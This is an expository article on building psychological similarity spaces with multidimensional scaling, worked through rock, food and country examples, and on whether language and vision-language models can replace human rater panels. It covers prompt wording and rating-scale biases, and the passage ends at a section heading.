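# Model-generated similarity ratings and multidimensional scaling as a substitute for human rater panels

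## Psychological spaces and the cost of human similarity ratings

Psychologists often want to know how people perceive a set of items, such as pictures, sounds or foods, without telling them what to attend to. One long-standing method is to ask people how similar pairs of items are and turn their ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. The mapping technique, multidimensional scaling (MDS), took its modern form in papers by Roger Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964. It requires a great many ratings, and since 2023 researchers have tried collecting them from AI models instead of people.

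Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2017) collected human similarity ratings of rocks in *Toward the development of a feature-space representation for a complex natural category*. They picked one typical picture for each of 30 kinds of rock, such as granite, obsidian and marble, and showed the pictures in pairs to 82 undergraduates with no training in classifying rocks. Each student rated all 435 pairs from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar), on whatever basis seemed right. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and searched for 30 points whose distances would reproduce the averages. The distances accounted for 71.3% of the variance in the average ratings with two coordinates per rock, and 96.6% with eight.

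A map with eight coordinates per rock has 234 free parameters to fit 435 averages, so the close fit proves little by itself. Better evidence came from a separate group of people, who rated each rock directly on properties such as lightness and grain size. The students who compared the pairs were not asked about lightness, yet after the researchers rotated the map, positions along one direction correlated at 0.965 with the direct ratings of lightness.

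A *similarity rating* is the number a student gives to a pair. A *rater panel* is the group of people whose ratings researchers collect and usually average. The coordinates make up a *psychological space*, in which items that people judge similar lie close together. An *axis* is a direction in that space that has a psychological meaning, such as dark to light (many papers say "dimension"). A *surrogate* is a model whose ratings researchers use in place of a panel's.

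### What the maps are for

Formal theories of categorization and memory take items' coordinates as input. The generalized context model, for instance, assigns an item to a category according to its summed similarity to remembered members, which it computes from the coordinates. Experimenters know the coordinates of laboratory shapes because they chose the sizes and angles, but they have to estimate those of rocks and foods.

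A similarity map is useful when it predicts something other than the ratings used to build it. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026), in *Food, mammals, & countries*, built maps of 80 foods, 80 countries and 80 mammals from panel ratings. They then trained new participants on 12 items from one of the sets and asked them to estimate a quantity for the other 68: carbohydrate content for foods, life expectancy for countries, or days until female maturity for mammals. The map coordinates explained 87% of the variance in the average estimates for foods, 88% for countries and 76% for mammals. They explained much less of the variance in individual participants' estimates, averaging 46%, 38% and 56% respectively. Some participants may have learned little in training or relied on cues that the maps lack.

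The maps can also help predict memory errors. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, used maps of everyday objects to predict how often people would wrongly "recognize" new pictures from each category, and report reasonable success on preliminary evidence. White, Daggett and Hout (2024), in *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, describe an earlier experiment in which people saw 16 pictures of the same sort of object and had to pick the one they had seen before. When they were wrong, they tended to pick a picture similar to the right one.

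Researchers also use human ratings to evaluate automatic measures of similarity. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland) compared people's ratings of photographs with distances computed by 24 image-processing networks. The two agreed well overall, but the networks placed very similar pictures too far apart, which matters to anyone using them to find near-duplicates.

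### Shepard's law

In 1987 Shepard proposed a law that connects distance on the map to behaviour. A person who learns that one item has some property will extend the property to other items less and less readily the farther away they lie, and the decline is roughly exponential:

s = exp(−cd)

Here d is the distance between two items, s is their similarity (or the strength of generalization from one to the other), and c is a positive number that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, similarity falls fastest at short distances, from 1 at distance 0 to 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3.

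Shepard and Kannappan explain this particular curve in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose someone eats a berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to a natural kind whose members share the poison. That kind occupies a region of the person's psychological space, but the person doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges lie. The chance that a new berry is poisonous is then the chance that a region covering the first berry also covers the new one.

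On a single axis, suppose the regions are intervals whose length m has density c·exp(−cm), which assumes as little as possible beyond an average length of 1/c. Longer intervals are more likely to cover any given point, so among intervals that cover the first berry, the density of m is proportional to m·exp(−cm). If m is greater than d, a fraction (m − d)/m of these intervals also cover a second berry at distance d. Multiplying these two expressions, integrating over all lengths above d, and dividing by the total for the first berry gives the probability that an interval covering the first berry also covers the second, which is exactly exp(−cd). Other reasonable assumptions about the sizes of regions give approximately the same curve.

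For decades the evidence for the law came mostly from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They used existing similarity ratings and also asked 2,406 new participants questions such as how likely one pictured animal was to have a certain (fictitious) enzyme if another had it. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the enzyme answers and the plain similarity ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables, so the two questions are not interchangeable. The exact shape of the curve is also not fully settled, since a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, which has d² in place of d, fitted somewhat better than the exponential for the distances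 that Carstensen and colleagues took from image networks.

### How many ratings a map needs

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Some researchers instead collect triplet judgments, where a person picks the odd one out of three items, and the number of possible triplets grows even faster.

| Items | Distinct pairs | Distinct triplets |
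|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 280,840 |
| 360 | 64,620 | 7,711,320 |

The last row is the size of the full rock collection, which has 12 pictures of each of the 30 kinds. Judging every pair once takes 64,620 ratings. White and colleagues estimate that 66 pairs take 5 to 10 minutes, and at that pace one person would need about 80 to 165 hours. People tire long before that, and their sense of what counts as a 7 drifts.

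Nosofsky and colleagues therefore divided the work among 274 students, who each gave 465 ratings, for a total of 127,410, or about two per pair. The eight-dimensional map they fitted to these data accounted for 97.2% of the variance in the average ratings between kinds of rock, but only 27.6% of the variance in the ratings between individual pictures, where each value comes from only one or two people.

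A dependable average requires many ratings of each pair. Izydorczyk and Bröder aimed for about 30 and recruited over 700 people for each of their three sets of 80 items, paying each person £2.50 for 15 minutes' work. Each person rated 158 pairs, 5% of the pairs in a set. The researchers then excluded many participants, mostly for failing attention checks or disagreeing too much with the other raters, which left 607 of 757 in the food study and 520 of 787 in the country study. The remaining participants across the three studies provided over 280,000 ratings. Reliability (the agreement between averages from random halves of the panel, adjusted for the size of the whole panel) was 0.94 for foods, 0.87 for countries and 0.97 for mammals.

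Collecting ratings at the same density for 360 rocks would take about 1.9 million ratings from more than 12,000 people, before any exclusions. At the same rate of pay, this would cost about £31,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. For 1,000 items, it would take about 95,000 people and £237,000.

### Earlier ways to save ratings

The spatial arrangement method, which Robert Goldstone introduced in 1994, puts many items on a screen at once and asks people to drag similar ones together. The computer then records the distance between every pair. According to White and colleagues, arranging 12 items takes 2 to 3 minutes. Because a screen is flat, each arrangement can show only two dimensions. Averaging over many people's arrangements can reveal more, but Nosofsky and colleagues decided against using the method for rocks because of evidence that it underestimates the number of dimensions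 in a complex set. Nosofsky and Osth also worried that people tend to spread items out to fill the screen, so nearly identical apples may end up looking as varied as backpacks. Triplet judgments avoid the rating scale, so there is no question of what a 7 means, but the table shows that there are too many triplets to collect them all, so researchers have to sample some and infer the rest.

Software can also reduce the need for human ratings by computing similarities. An image network turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and calculating the distances between embeddings takes almost no computation. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, compared such embeddings with human ratings for six sets of 120 photographs. Unmodified, the embeddings explained 37% of the variance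 in the ratings on average. Giving each number its own weight, fitted to human data, raised this to 49% for pictures not used in the fitting.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, used verbal descriptions to predict similarity ratings for the same photographs. They reasoned that people describe similar things in similar ways, and that the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of items. They collected about 15 short descriptions of each picture, or roughly 1,800 for a set of 120, where the rating study had needed 71,400 judgments. The language model BERT turned the descriptions into embeddings, which explained 46% of the variance for new pictures, slightly less than the image network. Embeddings of plain labels such as "red onion", from a different language system, explained 63%, and the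 two together explained 66%. However, the reduction in human judgments is smaller than it appears, because these figures also depend on weights fitted to human similarity ratings. Without those weights, the BERT embeddings explained 23%.

In *Cheaper Spaces*, Moullec and Douven (2024) proposed using ready-made word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, with no new data from people. They found that some collections of these vectors approximate human similarity judgments quickly and at low cost. This method suits items with different names, but it doesn't help with two pieces of granite, which share a word and may look quite different.

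### Asking a model, and three ways to check the answers

The most direct way to save raters' time is to ask a model the same question the panel was asked. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) did this with the rock collection in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so they could show it two rocks, ask for a rating from 1 to 9, and repeat this for all 64,620 pairs. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of items, but each rating no longer takes a person's time.

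Testing whether a model's similarity ratings can replace a human panel's means checking whether they correlate with the panel's ratings, whether the axes of the model's space correspond to the human ones, and whether that space predicts what people do. A model may pass one of these tests and fail another. Most comparisons of people and models have used only the first. Sanders and colleagues object that people and a model may use the same axes but weight them differently, in which case the correlation will understate how much they share.

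An invented example shows how large the effect can be. It uses four rocks: dark and fine-grained, dark and coarse, light and fine-grained, and light and coarse. For people, a difference in lightness counts for 3 units of distance and a difference in grain counts for 1. One surrogate reverses these weights. Another gives lightness the same weight as people do but has no grain axis.

| The two rocks differ in | Distance for people | Surrogate with weights reversed | Surrogate without a grain axis |
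|---|---|---|---|
| lightness only | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| grain only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| both | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 |

Across the six pairs (two of each type), distances from the surrogate with reversed weights correlate with the human distances at −0.38, even though this surrogate has both axes and orders the rocks correctly on each. Distances from the surrogate without a grain axis correlate at above 0.99. Someone choosing by correlation alone would therefore pick the surrogate that does not distinguish a fine-grained dark rock from a coarse one.

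The choice would matter if the task depended on grain, so the third question needs its own test. Even a perfect match to human axes would not settle it, because people may sort, remember or estimate by features they ignore when rating similarity. Izydorczyk and Bröder make this point about maps built from human ratings, and it applies equally to maps built from a surrogate's ratings. The test is how well the map predicts behaviour that was not used to build it, such as the category choices of people who have learned to classify rocks.

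## How multidimensional scaling turns ratings into coordinates

The two main versions of multidimensional scaling (MDS) both start from a table of dissimilarities, one number for each pair of items. Classical MDS treats the dissimilarities as distances and solves for the coordinates in a single matrix calculation. Nonmetric MDS uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities and improves a trial set of coordinates step by step. With either method, the analyst must choose how many axes to keep and which way they should point.

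### Classical MDS

Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, traces the classical method to a 1938 paper by Young and Householder. Torgerson (1952), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, extended it to psychological data, which contain errors. Gower arrived at the method independently in 1966.

In a simple example, a panel rates four rocks: light and coarse, light and fine, dark and coarse, and dark and fine. To the raters, a difference in lightness counts for 4 units of distance and a difference in grain for 2. The rocks then lie at the corners of a rectangle, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and rocks that differ in both respects are √20, or about 4.47, units apart. An analyst must reconstruct this rectangle from the panel's average ratings alone.

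The first step turns similarities into dissimilarities, for example by subtracting each rating from 9, the top of the scale. The second step squares them. The third, called double-centring, subtracts from each squared value the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. In matrix form:

B = −½ J D² J

Here D² is the table of squared dissimilarities and J is the matrix that subtracts means (the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n, for n items). In the example, every row of D² contains 0, 4, 16 and 20, so every mean is 10.

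| The two rocks differ in | Average rating | Dissimilarity | Squared | Entry in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (a rock and itself) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| grain only | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| lightness only | 5 | 4 | 16 | −3 |
| both | 4.53 | 4.47 | 20 | −5 |

Each entry in B is a scalar product, found by multiplying two rocks' coordinates on each axis and adding the results. For the two light rocks, it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Double-centring produces these scalar products because the squared distance between two points equals the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their scalar product, where a point's length is its distance from the centre of the map. Subtracting the row and column means removes the squared lengths, and multiplying by −½ leaves the scalar product.

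The last step is to find the eigenvectors of B. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per rock, that is only rescaled when multiplied by B. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The list (½, ½, −½, −½) separates light rocks from dark ones and has an eigenvalue of 16. The list (½, −½, ½, −½) separates coarse from fine and has an eigenvalue of 4. The other two eigenvalues are 0. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives coordinates of ±2 for lightness and ±1 for grain, which are the corners of the original rectangle.

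Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates along its axis, so lightness accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the spread. Keeping only that axis would give distances of 0, 4 and 4 instead of the true 2, 4 and 4.47. Meulman notes that the errors in classical MDS distances are always underestimates like these, although this is guaranteed only when the dissimilarities are true distances.

### Negative eigenvalues

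Ratings have no true zero. Subtracting them from 9 assumes that a 9 means no distance at all, but people may well give a 9 to two rocks that they can tell apart. Torgerson built this difficulty into his procedure. He first obtained "comparative distances", each equal to the true distance minus the same unknown constant, then estimated the constant, and only then worked out the number of axes and the coordinates. A wrong constant changes the map of the four rocks considerably:

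| Dissimilarity | Values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 9 − rating | 2, 4, 4.47 | 16, 4, 0, 0 |
| 10 − rating | 3, 5, 5.47 | 22.97, 6.97, 2.03, 0 |
| 8 − rating | 1, 3, 3.47 | 10.03, 2.03, 0, −1.03 |

Adding 1 to every dissimilarity creates a third axis that played no part in anyone's judgment. Subtracting 1 produces a negative eigenvalue. Squared coordinates can't add up to a negative number, so no four points in ordinary (Euclidean) space of any dimension have these distances, even though going directly from one rock to another is always shorter than going through a third. A parallelogram with sides of 1 and 3 and one diagonal of 3.47 has a second diagonal of 2.82, but here both diagonals would have to be 3.47.

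Real ratings nearly always produce some small negative eigenvalues, which analysts discard as noise. When a negative eigenvalue is about as large in magnitude as the eigenvalues of the axes they keep, the constant is wrong, the rating scale is distorted, or no single map fits the items.

### Nonmetric MDS

Shepard (1962), in *The analysis of proximities*, dropped the assumption that ratings measure distance directly and required only that more dissimilar pairs lie farther apart. According to Meulman, Shepard began with the items in a space with enough dimensions for their distances to match the order of the ratings perfectly, then reduced the number of dimensions while trying to preserve that order. In 1964, Joseph Kruskal, Shepard's colleague at Bell Labs, turned this into a statistical fitting problem by defining a measure of misfit, called stress, and a way to minimise it.

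Kruskal's method alternates between two steps. First, monotone regression finds the target values closest to the current distances that follow the order of the dissimilarities. Then the program moves the points to bring their distances closer to the targets.

Suppose that people find rocks P and Q most alike, P and R next, and Q and R least alike, and that the trial points for P, Q and R lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. In the raters' order, the distances are 1, 3 and 2. The last two are in the wrong order, so monotone regression replaces both with their average, which gives targets of 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The usual measure of misfit, Stress-1, is

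Stress-1 = √[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

where d is a distance on the map, d̂ is its target, and the sums run over all pairs. In the example it is √(0.5/14), or 0.19. The denominator is there because without it the program could reduce the misfit to nothing by shrinking the whole map to a point. Three points in a plane can lie exactly 1, 2.5 and 2.5 apart, so moving them there brings the stress to 0. With dozens of items, the targets usually conflict, and the program repeats the two operations until stress stops falling.

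An iterative MDS program may stop at an arrangement that isn't the best one. An item that starts on the wrong side of a cluster might have to pass through it to reach its proper place, and if that would raise the stress, the program leaves the item where it is. Analysts guard against such local minima by running the program from many random starting points or by starting from the classical solution. Classical MDS doesn't have this problem because it calculates its eigenvectors directly.

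Nonmetric MDS can also fit the ratings too easily. If the items form two groups, and every pair within a group is more alike than any pair across groups, the program can put each group at a single point, which erases all differences within the groups. The stress is then exactly 0. A very low stress is therefore a reason to look at the map before trusting it.

### What a distorted scale does to each method

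People's ratings probably distort distance. Under Shepard's law, similarity falls steeply at first and then levels off as distance grows, so subtracting similarity from a constant compresses the large distances. When Carstensen and colleagues compared ratings of photographs with distances from image networks, a straight line accounted for 68% of the variance in averaged ratings and an exponential curve for 82%. The lower limit of the rating scale compresses large distances further. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of two foods in Izydorczyk and Bröder's study was only 0.17, and salmon and chocolate scored 0.00, so a pair even less alike could not score lower.

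For example, if ten items are spaced evenly along a line and raters report the square root of each distance, the true axis accounts for only 62% of the spread in classical MDS. A second axis accounts for 16% and separates the items at both ends of the line from those in the middle. On a plot, the line becomes an arch, and an analyst might look for psychological meaning in the second axis, even though it exists only because of the scale. In nonmetric MDS, the original line still fits perfectly, with zero stress, because taking square roots keeps the pairs in the same order.

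Averaging the ratings before scaling slightly weakens nonmetric MDS's protection against differences in how raters space the scale, because it can change the order of the pairs. Suppose that two raters both give one pair a 5, and give another pair a 1 and an 8. The first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If both raters had used a scale that squares these numbers, the second pair would have had the higher average, 32.5 against 25. Rounding is a bigger problem, because a rater who gives most pairs the same few numbers, as OpenAI's GPT-4o tends to do with its skewed use of the scale, loses some of the order that nonmetric MDS depends on.

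Meulman points out that Kruskal's approach also gave researchers a third option, which often goes unnoticed. They can minimise the stress using the original dissimilarities, without monotone regression. Like classical MDS, this method uses the actual values of the dissimilarities, but it fits distances instead of scalar products.

### How many axes to keep

Adding an axis can't make the best possible fit worse, so choosing by stress alone would always favor more axes. The traditional method is to plot stress against the number of axes and stop where the curve flattens. Kruskal also suggested rough labels, calling a stress of 0.2 poor, 0.1 fair and 0.05 good. But a few items are easier to fit than many, so the same stress can mean different things in studies with different numbers of items. Izydorczyk and Bröder compared their stress values with those from randomly generated dissimilarities,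 and all three of their sets did significantly better than chance.

The researchers chose the number of axes by cross-validation. They removed the dissimilarity of one pair, fitted a map to the rest, and predicted the missing value from the distance between the two items on the map. They repeated this for all 3,160 pairs in each set, with every number of axes from 1 to 20. An axis that only fits noise makes these predictions worse. The error was lowest with 14 axes for foods and 10 each for countries and mammals. The final maps had stress values of 0.04 for foods, 0.07 for countries and 0.05 for mammals. Countries, which had the highest stress, also had the least reliable ratings.

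The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a quicker alternative. It charges for every coordinate:

BIC = N ln(SSE/N) + k ln N

N is the number of pairs, SSE is the sum of the squared differences between dissimilarities and map distances, and k is the number of fitted coordinates. A lower score is better. This form assumes normally distributed errors with equal variance. With 30 rocks and 435 pairs, another axis adds about 30 coordinates, which raises the second term by about 182. The axis therefore lowers the score only if it removes more than about a third of the remaining squared error. Nosofsky and colleagues' eight-axis rock map is borderline by this standard. Going from two axes to eight reduced the unexplained variance from 28.7% to 3.4%, which is an average reduction of about 30% of the remaining variance per added axis.

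Researchers may also stop at the number of axes they can interpret, which is often smaller. Izydorczyk and Bröder could describe a few of theirs. One mammal axis seemed to separate land animals from sea animals, and the first country axis roughly followed national development. They didn't try to interpret all 14 food axes and didn't need to, because they used the whole set of coordinates to predict people's estimates. But anyone asking whether a model and a panel share an axis needs to be able to identify it.

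### Which way the axes point

Distances between points don't change if the whole map turns, flips or shifts. If the rectangle of rocks turns by 45 degrees, the light coarse rock moves from (2, 1) to (0.71, 2.12) and the light fine rock from (2, −1) to (2.12, 0.71). They are still 2 units apart, and all other distances are unchanged, but each coordinate is now a mixture of lightness and grain. If X is the table of coordinates and R is a rotation, the scalar products after the rotation are (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the same as before. No amount of rating data can therefore recover R.

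Classical MDS gives a definite answer only because, by convention, it puts the first axis along the direction in which the items are most spread out, the second along the widest direction at right angles to it, and so on. This convention recovered lightness and grain in the example because the rocks formed a rectangle that was longer in one direction. If the two differences had counted equally, the rocks would have formed a square, the two eigenvalues would have been the same, and all orientations would have been equally good. Izydorczyk and Bröder used the same convention for their nonmetric maps, so their first country axis is the widest direction and need not correspond to a single psychological quality.

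Because of this freedom, researchers line up two maps before comparing them, usually by Procrustes alignment. To interpret an axis, they need other evidence, most often direct ratings of a named attribute such as lightness. Regression then finds the combination of coordinates that best predicts these ratings. For the rectangle turned by 45 degrees, the regression gives the two coordinates equal weight, so lightness runs along the direction halfway between the two axes.

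A regression with many coordinates will find a direction that correlates somewhat with almost any attribute. With 30 items and eight coordinates, the best direction for an attribute unrelated to the map will explain, on average, 8/29 of its variance, a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation of 0.965 for lightness in the rock study is far higher, which is good evidence that the map contains lightness, though the raters may have been responding to something that goes with lightness, such as the kind of mineral.

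### Raters who weight the axes differently

A second way to fix the axes uses disagreement between raters. Before 1970, most researchers averaged the panel's ratings and treated individual differences as noise. Carroll and Chang (1970), in *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*, assumed instead that all raters share the same axes but give them different weights. In their model, known as INDSCAL, the distance between items j and k for rater i is

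d = √[ Σ w (x_j − x_k)² ]

where the sum runs over the axes, x_j and x_k are the two items' coordinates on an axis, and w is the weight that rater i gives to it. A weight of 0 means that the rater ignores the axis. In a 2016 note for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser credits the distance formula to C. B. Horan, who submitted it to a journal in 1964 but died in a road accident before its publication in 1969.

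Suppose Ann judges the four rocks as before, with a distance of 4 for lightness and 2 for grain. Ben weights lightness by ¼ and grain by 4, so his distances are 2 for lightness and 4 for grain. For both of them, rocks that differ in both respects are 4.47 apart. Averaging the two sets gives 3, 3 and 4.47, and classical MDS turns these into eigenvalues of 10, 10 and −1. The average map is a square whose axes could point in any direction. One eigenvalue is negative, even though Ann's distances and Ben's would each fit a flat map exactly.

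Analysing the two raters separately but on shared axes recovers lightness and grain as the axes. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, two rocks that differ only in grain would differ equally along both axes, and so would two rocks that differ only in lightness. Reweighting the rotated axes would therefore scale both kinds of difference by the same factor. But going from Ann to Ben means halving one kind of difference and doubling the other, which reweighting can do only along the original axes. If Ann and Ben had used the same weights, their ratings would not have determined the orientation of the axes.

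To fit the model, Carroll and Chang double-centred each rater's table separately, which gives scalar products of the form Σ w x_j x_k. Each term in the sum is a product of three unknowns, a weight and two coordinates. Their program treated the two sets of coordinates as separate, held two of the three sets of unknowns fixed, and solved for the third by ordinary linear regression. It cycled through the sets until the values settled, by which point the two sets of coordinates should agree.

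INDSCAL works best with a complete or nearly complete table from each rater, which large studies can't provide. Izydorczyk and Bröder therefore had to average ratings across people, but they still found signs of real disagreement. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the others was 0.77 for mammals, 0.69 for foods and 0.54 for countries, though some of the shortfall from 1 is noise in individual answers. The researchers suggest that future studies could collect extra ratings of selected pairs from each person and use them to adjust the weights on the shared map.

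### Tversky's objections

All of these methods assume that similarity behaves like distance, but Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of similarity* that it doesn't. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Similarity seems to violate this. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

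Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A and B are the features of the two items, and f measures how much a set of features counts. Shared features (A ∩ B) raise similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. If α is larger than β, the features that only the first-named item has count for more, so the judgment is asymmetric. Suppose f is 3 for the features the two countries share, 1 for those only North Korea has, and 5 for those only China has, about which people know more. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, while China's similarity to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2.

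Defenders of spatial models replied that asymmetry often comes from the individual items more than from the relation between them. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that a model can keep a symmetric map if it adds a term for how prominent or familiar each item is. Carol Krumhansl had suggested in 1978 that similarity also depends on how crowded the map is around each item, which can differ between the two. Most rating studies don't measure this asymmetry. Izydorczyk and Bröder, for instance, put the two items side by side in random order and averaged the answers. That is reasonable for making a map, but it means that a good fit is no evidence that people's judgments are symmetric.

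The triangle inequality is hard to test because ratings have no true zero. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 break the rule, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. Adding a large enough constant will make any set of ratings satisfy the rule, but it can also create axes that nobody used, as in the example of the four rocks. A more natural explanation for violations is that people change the weights of the axes from one comparison to the next, with geography mattering most for Jamaica and Cuba, and politics for Cuba and Russia. Distances obey the rule as long as the weights stay fixed. This explanation is plausible, but a theory that lets the weights change freely for each pair could explain almost any set of ratings.

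The objection about features has held up best. A continuous axis suits lightness, which varies by degrees, but it is an awkward way to represent whether a country has a coastline. *On the similarity of features* argues that Tversky's alternative can't explain similarity from scratch, because people pick out features by judging what is similar to what. Izydorczyk and Bröder note that researchers have traditionally used spatial models for perceptual items and feature models for conceptual ones, and that hybrids might suit sets such as foods and mammals better than either.

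Asking a model for the ratings doesn't avoid these problems. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend MDS for studying language models, and they consider Tversky's critique directly relevant to AI systems, which represent information as vectors. A model that rates a pair differently when the two items are swapped raises the same problem as a person who does. Averaging the two ratings produces a table that MDS can use, but it discards a difference that might also exist in people.

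## Collecting ratings from a model, and what is lost when it replaces a panel

To replace a panel with a model, researchers split the rating task into separate requests. Sanders and colleagues sent GPT-4o each pair of rock pictures with a short description of the study and an instruction to answer with a single number and no explanation. Each request starts afresh, so fatigue and drifting standards don't affect the ratings. But the model also rates each pair without information about how varied the whole set is. People pick this up as they go and can use it to decide which pairs deserve a 1 or a 9.

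### Four ways to get similarity data

Triplet judgments are the main alternative to pairwise ratings. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked language models questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The answers contain no numbers, so an ordinal embedding program finds coordinates that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The program assumes that a choice is more predictable when one of the two distances is much shorter than the other. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), the number of random triplets needed grows in proportion to nd log n, for n items and d axes. For 360 items and eight axes, that is about 17,000, multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise and the accuracy required.

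Researchers can also ask a model to rate one attribute at a time directly. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, showed five models the 360 rocks one by one and asked them to rate ten attributes, such as lightness and grain size. This took only 3,600 requests per model, but the researchers had to know which attributes to ask about. Three of the ten, including whether a rock has fragments embedded in a fine-grained background, had not appeared in the map made from human similarity ratings, although people used them when learning to classify rocks.

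Distances between stored embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image network produces, involve no judgment. A researcher can reword a prompt to ask how similar two rocks are in grain alone, but embedding distances have no prompt to reword. Sanders and colleagues suggest that a model given both pictures together can compare them directly, while embedding distances are calculated from two descriptions made separately. They didn't test this explanation.

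| Method | What the model receives | Requests for 360 items |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings | two items and a rating scale | 64,620 |
| Triplet judgments | three items | about 17,000 times a constant |
| Direct ratings | one item and one attribute | 360 per attribute |
| Embedding distances | one item and no question | 360 |

### Wording, scales and example images

Giving a model exactly the same instructions as the panel doesn't always work, even though it seems fair. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people were asked only which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Most of the language models scored around 0% on the same question. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were almost certainly answering in a form that the scoring couldn't use. They did better when also told to reply with exactly one word. Dickson and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and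 for five of the attributes they had to tell the models not to reply with an apology.

The endpoints of the scale also affect the ratings, because models favor certain numbers. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100 and gave far too many scores of 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at other round numbers. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports a similar bias in a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers exactly 7.0, which converts to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, its most frequent score was the maximum, which converts to 100. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids these odd endpoints, but a model may still favor some digits.

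Translating the questions can change the answers too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models a workplace questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. Switching from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, on scales of five or seven points. Repeating the questionnaire in the same language moved it by 0.05. The two language versions still correlated at 0.889, so the items mostly kept their order.

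Example images helped some models much more than others. The people who rated the rocks' attributes had seen pictures illustrating low, medium and high values, and Dickson and colleagues tested the models with and without these pictures. The pictures raised Claude 3 Sonnet's average correlation with the panel's ratings across the ten attributes from 0.60 to 0.71 and Claude 3 Opus's from 0.42 to 0.57, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.81. For the two attributes that seemed most abstract, the researchers also tried longer definitions and nine examples instead of three, but neither change improved the ratings.

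### Two prompts for the same rocks

Sanders and colleagues found that GPT-4o's similarity ratings were skewed toward the low end of the scale compared with the panel's. In a second prompt, "encourage middle", they told the model to use the full range and to choose 4 or 5 when unsure. They also told it to reserve 1 and 2 for rocks that differed in every meaningful visual way, and 8 and 9 for rocks alike in almost all respects. The ratings spread out more, but neither prompt reproduced the panel's distribution.

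The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.923, and nonmetric MDS produced nearly identical maps from them. Nonmetric MDS uses only the order of the pairs, so the map would not have changed if the new prompt had only stretched the scale. Some pairs probably did change order, but each rock appears in 359 pairs, so a few changes have little effect on its position.

Skewed ratings would still harm any analysis that uses the numbers themselves. The panel in the previous section's example rated two rocks 7 if they differed only in grain, 5 if they differed only in lightness, and 4.53 if they differed in both. Suppose a surrogate rates these pairs 5, 2 and 1.5. The order is the same, so nonmetric MDS still fits the original rectangle perfectly. But classical MDS, applied to 9 minus the rating, gives eigenvalues of 44.6, 11.6, 4.4 and 0. The skew alone produces the third axis, which accounts for 7%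 of the spread.

The skew would also distort the curve in a test of Shepard's law, because the test depends on how fast similarity falls with distance. It would mislead anyone who treats pairs above a fixed rating as near-duplicates or fills gaps in a panel's table with a model's ratings.

Rewording the prompt does not reliably correct the ratings. The researchers knew that GPT-4o's ratings were too low because they could compare them with the panel's. Without a panel, they could not have told whether people really saw the rocks as that dissimilar.

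### The order of the items

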